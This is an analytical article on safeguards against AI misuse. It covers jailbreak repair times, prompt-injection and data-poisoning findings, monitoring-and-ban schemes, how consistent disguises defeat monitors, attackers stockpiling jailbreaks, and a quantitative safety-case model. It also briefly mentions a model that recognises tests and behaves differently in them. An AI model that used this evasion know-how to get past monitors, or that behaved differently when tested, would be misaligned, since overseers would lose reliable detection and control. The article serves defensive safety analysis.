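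Anthropic later tried the approach on attacks written by people. It split about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming into two halves by date, trained a classifier on variants of the jailbreaks in the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting by date makes sense, since a company always has to train on past attacks and face future ones. But the test is still easier than real deployment, because the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier, not the repaired one, and some were probably reusing techniques from the earlier half. The fall to 0.53% therefore shows how well the repair blocks attackers who don't know about it.

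Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Putting it into service sometimes took days. The machine learning is therefore a small part of the response time, and making it twice as fast would save about 20 minutes. Anthropic's plan for real incidents allows 1 to 10 days for such an adjustment and weeks to months for a new defence. Anthropic used this evidence of quick repair to support an estimate that a highly effective public universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five to ten.

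The repair also raised the classifier's false positive rate on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected to lower the rate by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology. Until it does, some biologists will lose access to answers, and a company that makes a repair like this every week could end up with a classifier its customers won't tolerate.

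Other repairs need no retraining. CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for the user, and combined them with an attack on the model. In some circumstances this would have let an attacker take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI also found faulty settings that let dangerous material in or out without passing through OpenAI's moderation, and Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. Engineers can correct these mistakes directly, but until they do, a classifier gives no protection on a route that bypasses it, however well it scores in tests.

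Government testers also found one universal jailbreak in Anthropic's system that the company chose not to patch individually. Instead, it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. Anthropic doesn't say how long that took, but in its plan it estimates that this sort of work takes weeks or months. A safety case that includes only the 40-minute figure would leave out the jailbreaks that are hardest to repair.

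### How much each repair covers

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* has a simple result about why the breadth of a repair matters. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the possible attacks as a finite list of N, from which the defender discovers one at a time at random. If each repair blocks only the attack that prompted it, the expected number of discoveries before the defender has blocked them all is:

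N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

The total is larger than N because, towards the end, most discoveries are of attacks the defender has already blocked. For 100 equally likely attacks, the total is about 519 discoveries. If the 100 attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair blocks a whole family, the defender needs only about 29. This reduction is the reason to generate variants of a jailbreak, which are meant to help the defender block its whole family with one repair.

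Real attacks vary in how easy they are to find, and a family that defenders seldom encounter can keep working for a long time however good the repairs are. If the defender has a 10% chance each week of discovering an attack from some family, the average wait for a discovery is ten weeks. If each repair then has only a 50% chance of working, the average wait for a successful repair is 20 weeks.

*What Victims Take Away* (2026) provides some evidence on repairs in use. It followed players who attacked one another's AI defences with prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a model's input to make it disobey its owner. When a breached player changed the defence, later attacks from the same family succeeded 22% of the time, down from 52% before the change. When the player changed nothing, later attacks succeeded 55% of the time. Success rates for the same families against other players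 barely changed, at 25% and 26%, so the attacks had not simply become worse.

A fall from 52% to 22% is useful but far smaller than a 240-fold reduction. The players were not professional security teams and the target was different, so the figures do not show that a company's repairs would do as badly. However, attackers in this setting could respond to the repair, unlike in the laboratory tests. Players also had to return to their accounts before they could repair a defence, and the owner returned within a week in only 27% of breaches.

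Attackers can also target automatic repair itself. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who submits corrupted jailbreak examples can make the retrained classifier block harmless requests or miss dangerous ones, even when those examples make up only 1% of its training data. A company that retrains quickly therefore still needs time to check its training data, and shortening the one to two hours Anthropic spends on evaluation may be a mistake.

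### The jailbreak nobody reports

All these repair times are measured from when the company already has an example of the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues explicitly assume that the company cannot recognise a harmful answer while the model is producing it but can do so afterwards. This is reasonable in terms of speed, because offline monitoring has more time. But in their benchmark a language model decided which attacks had succeeded, and the experiment treated its decisions as correct. Any jailbreak it missed was not counted as one, so the experiment could not measure how often monitoring would miss jailbreaks.

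Similarly, the prompts in Anthropic's test came from people the company had asked to attack its system. It therefore knew where to look for jailbreaks, whereas a criminal with a private jailbreak would not report it.

Bounties shorten this delay for jailbreaks that several people are likely to find. In 2025 Anthropic was offering up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. But someone who intends to use the jailbreak for a weapon may not care about the money.

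A company can test its detection without waiting for a real attack. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would run its offline monitoring on the accounts of bounty participants to see how well it identified people who had got past the defences. Because participants record what they did and when, the company could count how many successful attacks the monitoring missed and how many days it took to find the others. For the test to be fair, the staff reading the alerts should not know which accounts belong to participants.

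An argument that relies on stopping attackers in time would benefit most from figures on how long jailbreaks go unnoticed. Suppose an attacker uses a jailbreak for 40 days before the company notices, and the repair then takes three days. The attacker gets 43 days of help. If the company repaired it in one day, the attacker would still get 41.

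## Redwood Research's 2024 proposal to rely on monitoring and bans

Offline monitoring will miss some jailbreaks, but an attacker who needs hundreds of answers has hundreds of chances to be caught. Ryan Greenblatt based a scheme on this idea in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He argued that a company serving a dangerous model to customers could prevent catastrophic misuse even if the model were no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time.

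### Why a model cannot judge a request alone

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They said that people could misuse even a model that nobody could jailbreak, because the model sees a request but not what the user will do with the answer. Their main example is a phishing email, which may just tell someone that a deadline is near and ask them to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

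Redwood Research applies the same reasoning to biology. It says that information on creating pathogens is already online, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. Most questions a terrorist would ask along the way are ordinary bioengineering questions, so a model that refused them all would be useless to bioengineers.

This argument is more convincing for phishing than for biology. A bioweapons project that involves hundreds of questions will probably include a few that have almost no innocent explanation, such as how to get around a DNA supplier's customer checks.

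Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in places like email scanners. But they also think a company hosting a model can identify misuse afterwards far more easily than it can build safety into the model. An analyst can study hundreds of queries from one account, and may be able to compare them with an attack that has already happened. The risk of suspension or prosecution might also deter misuse. They added that developers in 2024 published too little for anyone to tell how well such monitoring worked.

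### A separate service for biology

Greenblatt's scheme begins with the model that most customers use. The company removes biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from the model's training data, and checks that the trained model is weak in those subjects. If no customer needs help with biology, the company can stop there.

If some do, the company trains a second version on the removed data and sells access to it separately. Customers must prove who they are, for instance with a passport, which makes it hard to hold several accounts and lets the police identify them. The service might cost five times as much as the main model, so that people use it only when they need to and their fees pay for the monitoring. The company also trains this version to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but Greenblatt doesn't rely much on that.

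Several automated monitors then check the queries and answers for signs of bioterrorism or jailbreaking. Greenblatt wants these monitors to differ, for example in the strength of their underlying models. One could check only the question and another only the answer, and the company could randomly reword the text or omit parts of it before a monitor checks it. The monitors might also be given the customer's earlier queries and stated reason for using the service, which would supply some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks.

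Human experts read the queries that the monitors rate most suspicious, perhaps 1% of the total, and might also read a few random queries from each user. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the company bans the user permanently, refers them to the FBI and considers suing them. The company also permanently bans users who attempt a jailbreak.

Experts take time to review queries, so the company can pause any user who has many waiting for review. It can also block more queries than its experts could read. In one of Greenblatt's examples, experts audit the most suspicious 0.2% of queries, while the system refuses the top 2% or sends them to a weaker model. However, attackers can learn from the refusals which wordings to avoid.

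Before relying on monitoring and bans, the company asks red teams of biologists and language-model experts to attack the scheme. The teams know the general design but not necessarily the private details, and they can practise on a copy built from downloadable models. The scheme passes if a team trying to get through about 50 varied bioterrorism queries has a very high chance of being detected. Greenblatt wants several teams to try.

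Customers who can train the model further are harder to handle, because they might teach it something the monitors can't recognize, such as a private code. Greenblatt suggests the company could offer such training only under large corporate contracts.

### One query in twenty

If the monitors have the same chance p of catching each query, and the attack needs n queries, then:

chance of catching the attacker = 1 − (1 − p)^n

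In Greenblatt's example, the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each harmful query (p), and an attack involves 100 such queries (n). The monitors therefore have a 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, chance of catching an attacker at least once, which is enough to end the attack. They catch half of all attackers within the first 14 queries.

Even if the company catches 99.4% of attackers, though, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds if 200 people try. Greenblatt therefore proposes that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into people who tried to build bioweapons with the model, the company must either shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable. At that catch rate, by the time the company has caught a fourth attacker, there is only about a 2% chance that another has already succeeded.

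The formula holds only if the company acts as soon as the monitors flag a query. Suppose an attacker sends 20 queries a day and an expert takes two days to reach the flagged one. Another 40 queries go through in the meantime, so a flag helps only if it comes within the first 60. The chance of stopping the attack falls to 95.4%, and about nine of the 200 attackers succeed. Pausing suspicious users, which Greenblatt lists as optional, therefore seems close to essential.

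### What the reviewers would have to read

The 5% catch rate applies when the experts can read only a limited number of queries. In Greenblatt's example, they audit the most suspicious 0.1%. Attackers are so rare that nearly all of these queries are harmless, so the false positive rate is also roughly 0.1%.

The number of reviewers this requires depends on traffic volume. The table is based on invented volumes and an assumed rate of 40 cases a day per reviewer, at about ten minutes per case.

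| Queries a day | Reviewers needed to audit 1% | To audit 0.1% | To audit 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 million | 250 | 25 | 3 |
| 10 million | 2,500 | 250 | 25 |
| 1 billion | 250,000 | 25,000 | 2,500 |

If a company audits 0.1% of queries and each review takes an expert ten minutes, a specialised service with a million queries a day could probably find the 25 biologists it needs. A general chatbot with a billion queries a day would need 25,000, which is more than it could find. This is a good reason to move biology to a separate service and charge more for it. The cost per query is less of a problem. At $60 an hour, each review costs $10, which adds one cent to the average query.

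The reviewers would also have a tedious job. Suppose one attacker sends 20 queries a day to the service that gets a million a day. The monitors flag about one of the attacker's queries a day, among 1,000 harmless ones, so each of the 25 reviewers sees a real case about once every five working weeks. If they miss a fifth of the real cases at random, the effective catch rate falls from 5% to 4%, and the company still stops 98.3% of attacks that need 100 queries.

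Wrongly judging a harmless case to be dangerous does more damage than the reverse mistake. If reviewers do this in 1% of harmless cases, they ban about ten innocent customers every day. If the FBI investigated each of them, the service would reach the cap and have to close on its first day.

### When the same trick works every time

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes each query has an independent 5% chance of being caught. A disguise that hides one query from the monitors may hide the next 99 too. If 20% of attackers have a method that always evades the monitors, the company can catch at most 80% of attackers, however many queries they send.

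The company would not see this from the average catch rate. If the monitors catch 6.25% of queries from most attackers and none from the 20% with the method, they still catch 5% overall, but about 40 of the 200 attackers succeed instead of one. The cap on investigations also helps much less, because the company misses one attacker for every four it catches. By the time it catches the fourth, there is a 59% chance that at least one other attacker has a method it can't detect.

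Greenblatt accepts that the scheme fails against someone who can consistently fool both the model and its monitors. He hopes that the variety of monitors will make this very hard, since the attacker has to fool all of them, including any that the company has kept secret. For example, a disguise might work on every monitor but one. If the company runs that monitor on a random tenth of queries and it flags half of the harmful ones it checks, it catches 5% of harmful queries. That brings the chance of stopping a 100-query attack back to 99.4%.

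Greenblatt also expects attackers to have few chances to practise before they are banned. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers supports this, since developing it took far more queries than anyone could send from one account on a service that bans users for attempting attacks. But an attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, or practise on a copy of the system, as Greenblatt's own red teams do.

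The red teams' results are therefore the best evidence on whether there is a method that always works, but a handful of teams is not enough. If one capable team in five could find such a method, five teams would all fail about a third of the time. It would take 14 teams to bring the chance that all of them fail below 5%.

### Attacks that need only a few answers

Greenblatt assumes that a novice would need at least hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands, to get substantial help towards a biological catastrophe. He says that he is not a biosecurity expert and doesn't know whether this is right. With the catch rate still at 5% per query, the results depend heavily on it:

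| Queries the attack needs | Chance of catching the attacker | Expected successes among 200 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 190 |
| 10 | 40% | 120 |
| 30 | 79% | 43 |
| 50 | 92% | 15 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1 |

In a footnote, Greenblatt considers a model that is dangerous after only 1 to 30 queries, because it occasionally has an excellent idea or points the user to exactly the right source. He thinks this probably wouldn't help a bioterrorist much, but allows that the disagreement might depend on this point. If he is wrong, the scheme as he describes it fails, because the monitors would need the high reliability that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. They could stop 99.4% of attacks that need 30 queries by catching about 16% of harmful queries, but would have to catch 99.4% of harmful queries to stop the same share of attacks that need only one.

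For its own safeguards, Anthropic estimates that a novice would need dozens of answers, which is already fewer than Greenblatt assumed. The number will probably fall as models improve, since a better model needs less back-and-forth to solve the same problem. Monitors have even fewer chances to catch an attacker because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, some of the attacker's questions look ordinary. If only 30 of an attacker's 100 queries look any different from a student's, the monitors have only 30 chances.

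### Why cybercrime allows more misses

Greenblatt's scheme is looser for cybercrime than for bioterrorism because one missed criminal adds only a little to a large existing total of harm, while one missed bioterrorist could cause a catastrophe. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so he expects a model to add to the damage mainly by making their work cheaper. He suggests that a company trying to keep the damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 cybercrime queries, which works out at $1,000 of damage per query.

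This means the monitoring can be weak. If the monitors catch only 1% of harmful queries, a criminal sends 100 on average before losing the account. Using up the allowance would take 1,000 such criminals, or 200 if each came back four times, under a new name each time.

The company can't easily remove hacking skills from a model that is good at programming, however, so it has to monitor the main service. Greenblatt proposes running cheap monitors on every query, running expensive ones on a random sample and on whatever the cheap ones flag, and having people audit perhaps 0.01% of queries. At a billion queries a day, that would take 2,500 reviewers. Identity checks may be impractical for so many customers. If so, the company would estimate the total damage from the misuse it finds, and introduce the checks only if the estimate passed a set threshold. Greenblatt recognises that customers may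 object to strangers reading their queries, and thinks companies should tell them not to expect privacy when using powerful models.

The figure of $1,000 per query now looks too low for the strongest models. Greenblatt's reasoning applied to models that were not "massively superhuman" and that helped hackers one query at a time. A single instruction to a model as autonomous as OpenAI's Astra may set off work that once took a skilled team. The company must catch nearly all attacks of that kind, as it must in biology.

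### Models that anyone can download

Greenblatt says his approach doesn't help at all with misuse of downloadable models, because their developers can't monitor or ban users. He suggests that developers should not release the weights of models that make bioweapons substantially easier to build, at least until defences against such weapons are strong enough.

The first step of his biology scheme still works after a download, because it changes the model itself. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried something similar for hacking in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model in October, with access through the company's own service and a promise to publish the weights by 4 November. The weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). So for about 12 days, Moonshot could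 have monitored every user of the model and banned any of them.

Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as it scaled up the later stages of training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before the release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

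Moonshot then measured the effect. Its test gives the model the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and the model has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
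| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival downloadable model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and a model that can exploit four out of five real flaws is still a capable hacking tool. General programming skill evidently accounts for most of this ability. Removing data may work better in biology, where a model can be good at most other things without knowing much virology.

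AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim as not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. This is a claim about uplift, and it is weaker than it sounds because the stronger models Moonshot has in mind are hosted, so their owners can still act against misuse. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model did about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. A criminal banned from Anthropic's service in June could therefore have had similar help from the released model by November, without anyone monitoring its use.

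Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, so a group with enough computing power could put hacking material back in. The 81% describes the model as Moonshot published it, and the company cannot recall the copies or find out how people have since trained them.

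## The 2025 example safety case from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research

Greenblatt's scheme describes what a company should build but includes no full method for calculating how much danger would remain. Clymer and colleagues, from Redwood Research, AISI and other institutions, proposed one in May 2025. They wrote a complete safety case for an imaginary company whose model, without safeguards, could help novices do large-scale harm. AISI said the aim was to connect safeguard tests to release decisions, since a company can't tell from a test result alone whether its safeguards are good enough.

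The attacker in this safety case is a lone novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Clymer and colleagues do not name the harm, though some of their evidence concerns pathogens. The company uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and bans. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice to afford, and every 24 hours it retrains its model and classifiers on any jailbreak it has found.

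### Eleven claims and their evidence

The top claim, that the assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold, rests on eleven others, all of which must be true:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model can raise the risk only by helping novices along one route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The company will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its written procedures |
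| The test requests resemble those a real attacker would make | Expert assessment |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | A comparison of the two, plus expert assessment |
| The red team is more capable than novices and wants to succeed | Hiring for skill, large payments, no shares in the company |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | An argument that it has neither the motive nor the ability to pretend |
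| The test does not overstate how much time bans cost an attacker | A separate red team, plus expert assessment |
| The estimate of current risk is not too low | Expert assessment |
| The forecast for the month after a total failure is not too low | Expert assessment |
| That forecast is below the threshold | The definition of the threshold |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written procedures, and the lack of any outsider likely to remove them |

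Six of the eleven claims depend at least partly on expert assessment. The safety case includes the claim about the model's behaviour because a model that recognised a test might refuse more strictly than usual. Clymer and colleagues thought that models could not yet do this reliably, but their judgement was about the models of 2025, and a company would have to check it again for each new model.

### Hours against answers

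To test the safeguards, experts on the harm first write requests that cover every stage of an attacker's project. The team building the safeguards never sees these requests, so it cannot tune its work to the test. If the requests are too dangerous to show to outsiders, the company can substitute safer ones that its model refuses just as firmly. The choice of requests matters a great deal, since Davies found that safeguards held about thirty times as long against biological requests as against other harmful ones.

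A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Some members are contractors paid a wage plus a bonus, and others are bounty hunters paid only for results. They can start with the easiest requests and use anything a novice could get, including other AI models and black-market jailbreaks. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Red team members can resubmit any number of times, subject to a rate limit such as once every five minutes.

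Each tester's results form an *evasion-cost curve*, which plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. One tester might have 5 answers after 10 hours and 20 answers after 30 hours. Because the curve records partial success, it avoids the fault Willison found in Anthropic's invited trial, where only a complete set of answers counted.

Constant bans would waste the testers' time, so the company instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their hours. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity check. Suppose a tester gets 20 requests answered in 30 hours and would have lost four accounts in that time. If each new account takes 10 hours to obtain, the curve shows 20 answers after 70 hours. OpenAI could have used a test like this to learn more about the bans it switched off for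 its British government testers.

Converting bans into hours works less well if an attacker can buy a verified account, because the attacker then spends mostly money rather than time. The second red team also cannot legally test how easy it is to use a stolen identity, so experts have to estimate it.

Daily repairs would limit a tester less than a novice in real use. Experts in the example judge that a novice cannot benefit from more than three answers a day, because the novice spends the rest of the day on other parts of the project. A tester has no laboratory work to do, so one who found a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next repair. The test therefore triggers a repair after three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

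If three a day is too low, the test makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. An attacker who could use 30 answers on the first day would get all 30 from the real service, while a tester would face repaired safeguards after the third. The daily schedule also assumes that the company learns of the jailbreak within a day and can fix it that quickly, whereas Anthropic allows 1 to 10 days for a simple adjustment.

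When jailbreaks are rare, the test will seldom put the repairs to use. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited versions of each jailbreak found and giving each to a different tester. The company then learns how the repairs perform in many cases instead of one.

The closest published figures since then come from Timm and colleagues, who estimated the dollar cost of finding one universal jailbreak. Their estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58, so a novice with $30,000 could afford about 500 jailbreaks. They did not measure how the cost grows with each further answer. They offer their test only as a minimum standard and say a full safety case also needs "deep risk modeling".

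### From hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues feed the curves into what they call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds in a year. Its quantities are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts a year | Experts |
| D | Average damage from a successful attempt | Experts |
| f(t) | How attackers' patience varies: the probability density of spending t days on an attempt | Experts |
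| p_none(t) | Chance of success after t days without the AI assistant | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the assistant and no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the assistant and its safeguards | Calculated |
| Q | Requests a day that an attacker makes of the unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| r | Number of requests answered so far | |
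| E(r) | Days spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | Red team |

The risk in each situation is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the chance of success averaged over attackers' patience:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

The red team's results enter through one more equation:

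p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who needs 100 answers and can use 10 a day takes r/Q = 10 days with the unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards for those 100 answers adds 40 days, the attacker finishes using them on day 50. The chance of success on day 50 with safeguards therefore equals the chance on day 10 without them, and attackers who give up before day 50 do not reach 100 answers.

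This example shows the effect on the total for ten attempts a year, each of which would cause $1 billion of damage if it succeeded. Every ten days of work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success with the unguarded model, but only 0.1 percentage points without AI. The last two columns show two ways 100 answers might require 40 days of evasion. In one, every request needs its own jailbreak, which takes 0.4 days. In the other, the attacker spends 40 days finding a universal jailbreak and then works at full speed.

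| Attacker's patience | Share of attackers | No AI | No safeguards | A jailbreak for each request | Universal jailbreak after 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60% | 0.2% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 50 days | 30% | 0.5% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 120 days | 10% | 1.2% | 24% | 4.8% | 16% |
| **Expected damage a year** | | **$39 million** | **$780 million** | **$156 million** | **$232 million** |

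Subtracting the $39 million in harm that would happen anyway gives an uplift of $117 million in the first case and $193 million in the second. If the threshold were $150 million, the company could release the model in the first case but not in the second, although "40 days for 100 answers" describes both. The difference comes almost entirely from the most patient tenth of attackers. A company that reports only how long its red team took to get a fixed number of answers omits how much more attackers could get by continuing.

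The printed formula for the risk without AI uses p_pre, the success rate with the unguarded model. This is almost certainly a misprint for p_none, which Clymer and colleagues define but never use. With p_pre, the risk without AI would be $780 million instead of $39 million, and the uplift in the first case would be minus $624 million, which would mean that releasing the model prevents damage. Any safeguard that slowed attackers at all would then pass.

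The equation for p_post wrongly gives no chance of success to someone who gives up after 20 days without finding the universal jailbreak, even though that person could have ignored the model and had a 0.2% chance. The table uses the 0.2%. A company should likewise use the chance of success without the model wherever the safeguards make the model less useful than no model.

Putting the average tester's time into the equation would also be a mistake. If half the attackers found the universal jailbreak in 5 days and the other half needed 75, the average would still be 40. But attackers willing to spend 50 days would succeed 4.75% of the time instead of 2%, because the faster half would have 45 days of unhindered help. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as varying between attackers, so a company can avoid this error by calculating the risk for each tester's curve and then averaging the results.

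A harder problem is that the model uses the same number of attempts, a, with and without AI, although a capable assistant may attract people who would otherwise never have tried. If the assistant doubled the attempts from 10 to 20 a year, the uplift in the first case would rise from $117 million to $273 million, with no change in the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues list among their assumptions that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They say that some of their assumptions are false but that a company can make all of them conservative. To do so for this one, the company would have to estimate how many extra people might try.

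They also assume that attempts are independent. One attacker's success, or even a detailed account of a failure, could help the next.

### When every safeguard fails at once

An estimate made before release goes out of date as people find and share jailbreaks. The imaginary company therefore follows three policies:

1. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. It keeps testing after release. The red team can spend months on an attack, and it searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks that others have found.
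3. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the company strengthens the safeguards within one month or restricts access to the model.

Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to test the one-month limit, which they call a grace period. Attackers begin at random times and make slow progress against the safeguards. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on all attackers progress as fast as they would with the unguarded model. Those who are partway through keep the progress they have already made.

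In the example, an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each request has a 2% chance of success by day 50, the same as someone using the unguarded model on day 10. If the universal jailbreak appears on day 50, another 30 days of work raise the attacker's chance to 8%, the same as on day 40 with the unguarded model. Without the universal jailbreak, those 30 days would raise it only to 3.2%.

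In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, which used parameters chosen for illustration, risk passed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. A company that acts within one month would have two months to spare. Clymer and colleagues say that one month is an arbitrary placeholder, but they are inconsistent about when it starts. The claim in the safety case counts from when the company identifies the risk, while a footnote includes the time needed to notice it. If the month covers only the response, the company must notice the jailbreak within the first two months.

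That may be realistic for the event they simulate. A jailbreak that every attacker is using must be easy to find, so a red team that searches the same forums should find it quickly. A private jailbreak could stay hidden much longer, but it would help fewer people.

The delay depends on how far below the threshold the company starts, so three months is not a general result. Under the simulation's method, the invented example, where uplift starts at $117 million a year, would pass a threshold of $150 million after two days and one of $500 million after about 30 days. A company that relies on a grace period therefore needs a wide margin, and it loses part of that margin each time it releases a more capable model with the same safeguards.

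The published pseudo-code, an outline of the simulation program, has some faults that overstate the risk and others that understate it. After the jailbreak appears, it counts an attacker's earlier progress twice. The attacker with an 8% chance would be assigned a 10% chance, which overstates the risk and so errs on the safe side.

But the outline also records a success on the day the attacker's patience runs out, not on the day the attacker succeeds. If someone willing to spend 120 days succeeds on day 70, the success is recorded 50 days late. If the program behind the published graph does the same, the three-month delay is overstated, possibly by a lot. In the invented example, where every day of help immediately raises the chance of success, recording successes as they happen would put the rate above $500 million on the first day. A real weapons project would leave more time, because a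 novice who is a week into it has nothing to release. How much more depends on how soon the earliest successes could come, which the company would have to ask its experts directly.

The simulation further assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people attack or when they start. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post with a simple model of attackers' timing, gives a reason to doubt this. Using a jailbreak makes the company more likely to discover and repair it, so an attacker may prefer to save it for a more capable model. In the post's model, the value of waiting d months is:

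(1 + d/τ) × 2^(−d/h)

Here τ is the number of months in which AI capabilities double, and h is the jailbreak's half-life in months, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. The best time to wait before using the jailbreak is about 1.44h − τ months. The post sets τ at 4.3 months, a figure from the evaluation group METR. A jailbreak with a half-life of a year is then worth saving for 13 months, which nearly doubles its expected value. If the half-life is under three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

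This is a toy model, and an attacker who needs money now may not wait. But it suggests that a quiet period after release is weak evidence that safeguards are strong. Several groups might also use their saved jailbreaks when the same new AI model comes out. Their attempts would then cluster when the company has the least experience defending it.

Clymer and colleagues accept that a one-month response would be too slow for harms that take only days. The company could shorten the grace period, but not below the time it needs to notice the jailbreak and agree on what to do.

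### Where the numbers come from

Most of the inputs to the uplift model are expert estimates, and the red team supplies only E(r). Even with a perfect evasion-cost curve, the result would be off by whatever factor the experts misjudged the number of attempts or the damage each would cause. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is still generally better than no model. They also warn that stacking cautious estimates could make the company "cry wolf".

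Measurements could replace some of these estimates. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should measure uplift in human users, which means comparing people who have the model with people who don't. This would supply evidence for both p_pre and p_none. Researchers can't let participants finish making a weapon, so experts would still have to judge how success at safer tasks translates into success at the real one.

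*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful way to collect expert estimates. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, discuss their answers and then revise them. A computer draws many random combinations from the ranges to produce a distribution of possible harm instead of a single figure. Murray and colleagues also estimate the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately, and account for AI increasing both, which removes one of the weaknesses in the 2025 uplift model.

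They tested one cybersecurity reviewer by secretly changing three of twelve estimates, and the reviewer objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention, but it is weaker evidence that the other nine estimates were right. Their method maps a model's scores on capability tests to the harm it could do, and their sample question to experts concerns a criminal group with full access to the model. The method therefore does not replace the evasion-cost curve, and a company would have to add the effect of its safeguards.

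Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, adjust for how a company releases its model. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success, the harm from each, and an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model open to the public through a company's service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for a downloadable model. This factor is the part that a case based on safeguards most needs, but they chose its values themselves for illustration and acknowledge that their evidence is weakest here.

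Their figures for harm are uncertain as well. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology they found too little evidence to give any figure, which is a problem because the safety case draws some of its evidence from pathogens.

Even if every estimate were reasonable, the safety case would still need all of its claims to be true. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in a top-level claim requires extremely high confidence in every sub-claim. If a company were 95% sure of each of the eleven claims, and they were independent, it could be only 57% sure that all of them were true. To be 95% sure of them all, it would need about 99.5% confidence in each. The claims are not really independent, since the same experts support several of them. The overall confidence could therefore be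 higher or lower than 57%, but one group's blind spot could undermine half the case.

There is still no accepted pass mark for safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them between companies. The draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 grades the severity of a single jailbreak, so it may help a company decide which jailbreaks are urgent, but it does not estimate total risk.

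### Whether companies should write safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not just because test planes don't crash. Clymer and colleagues' case partly answers this objection because testing continues after release, but it takes the model as given. Their appendix mentions removing dangerous material from the training data, which is the first step in Greenblatt's biology scheme, but the case does not use it.

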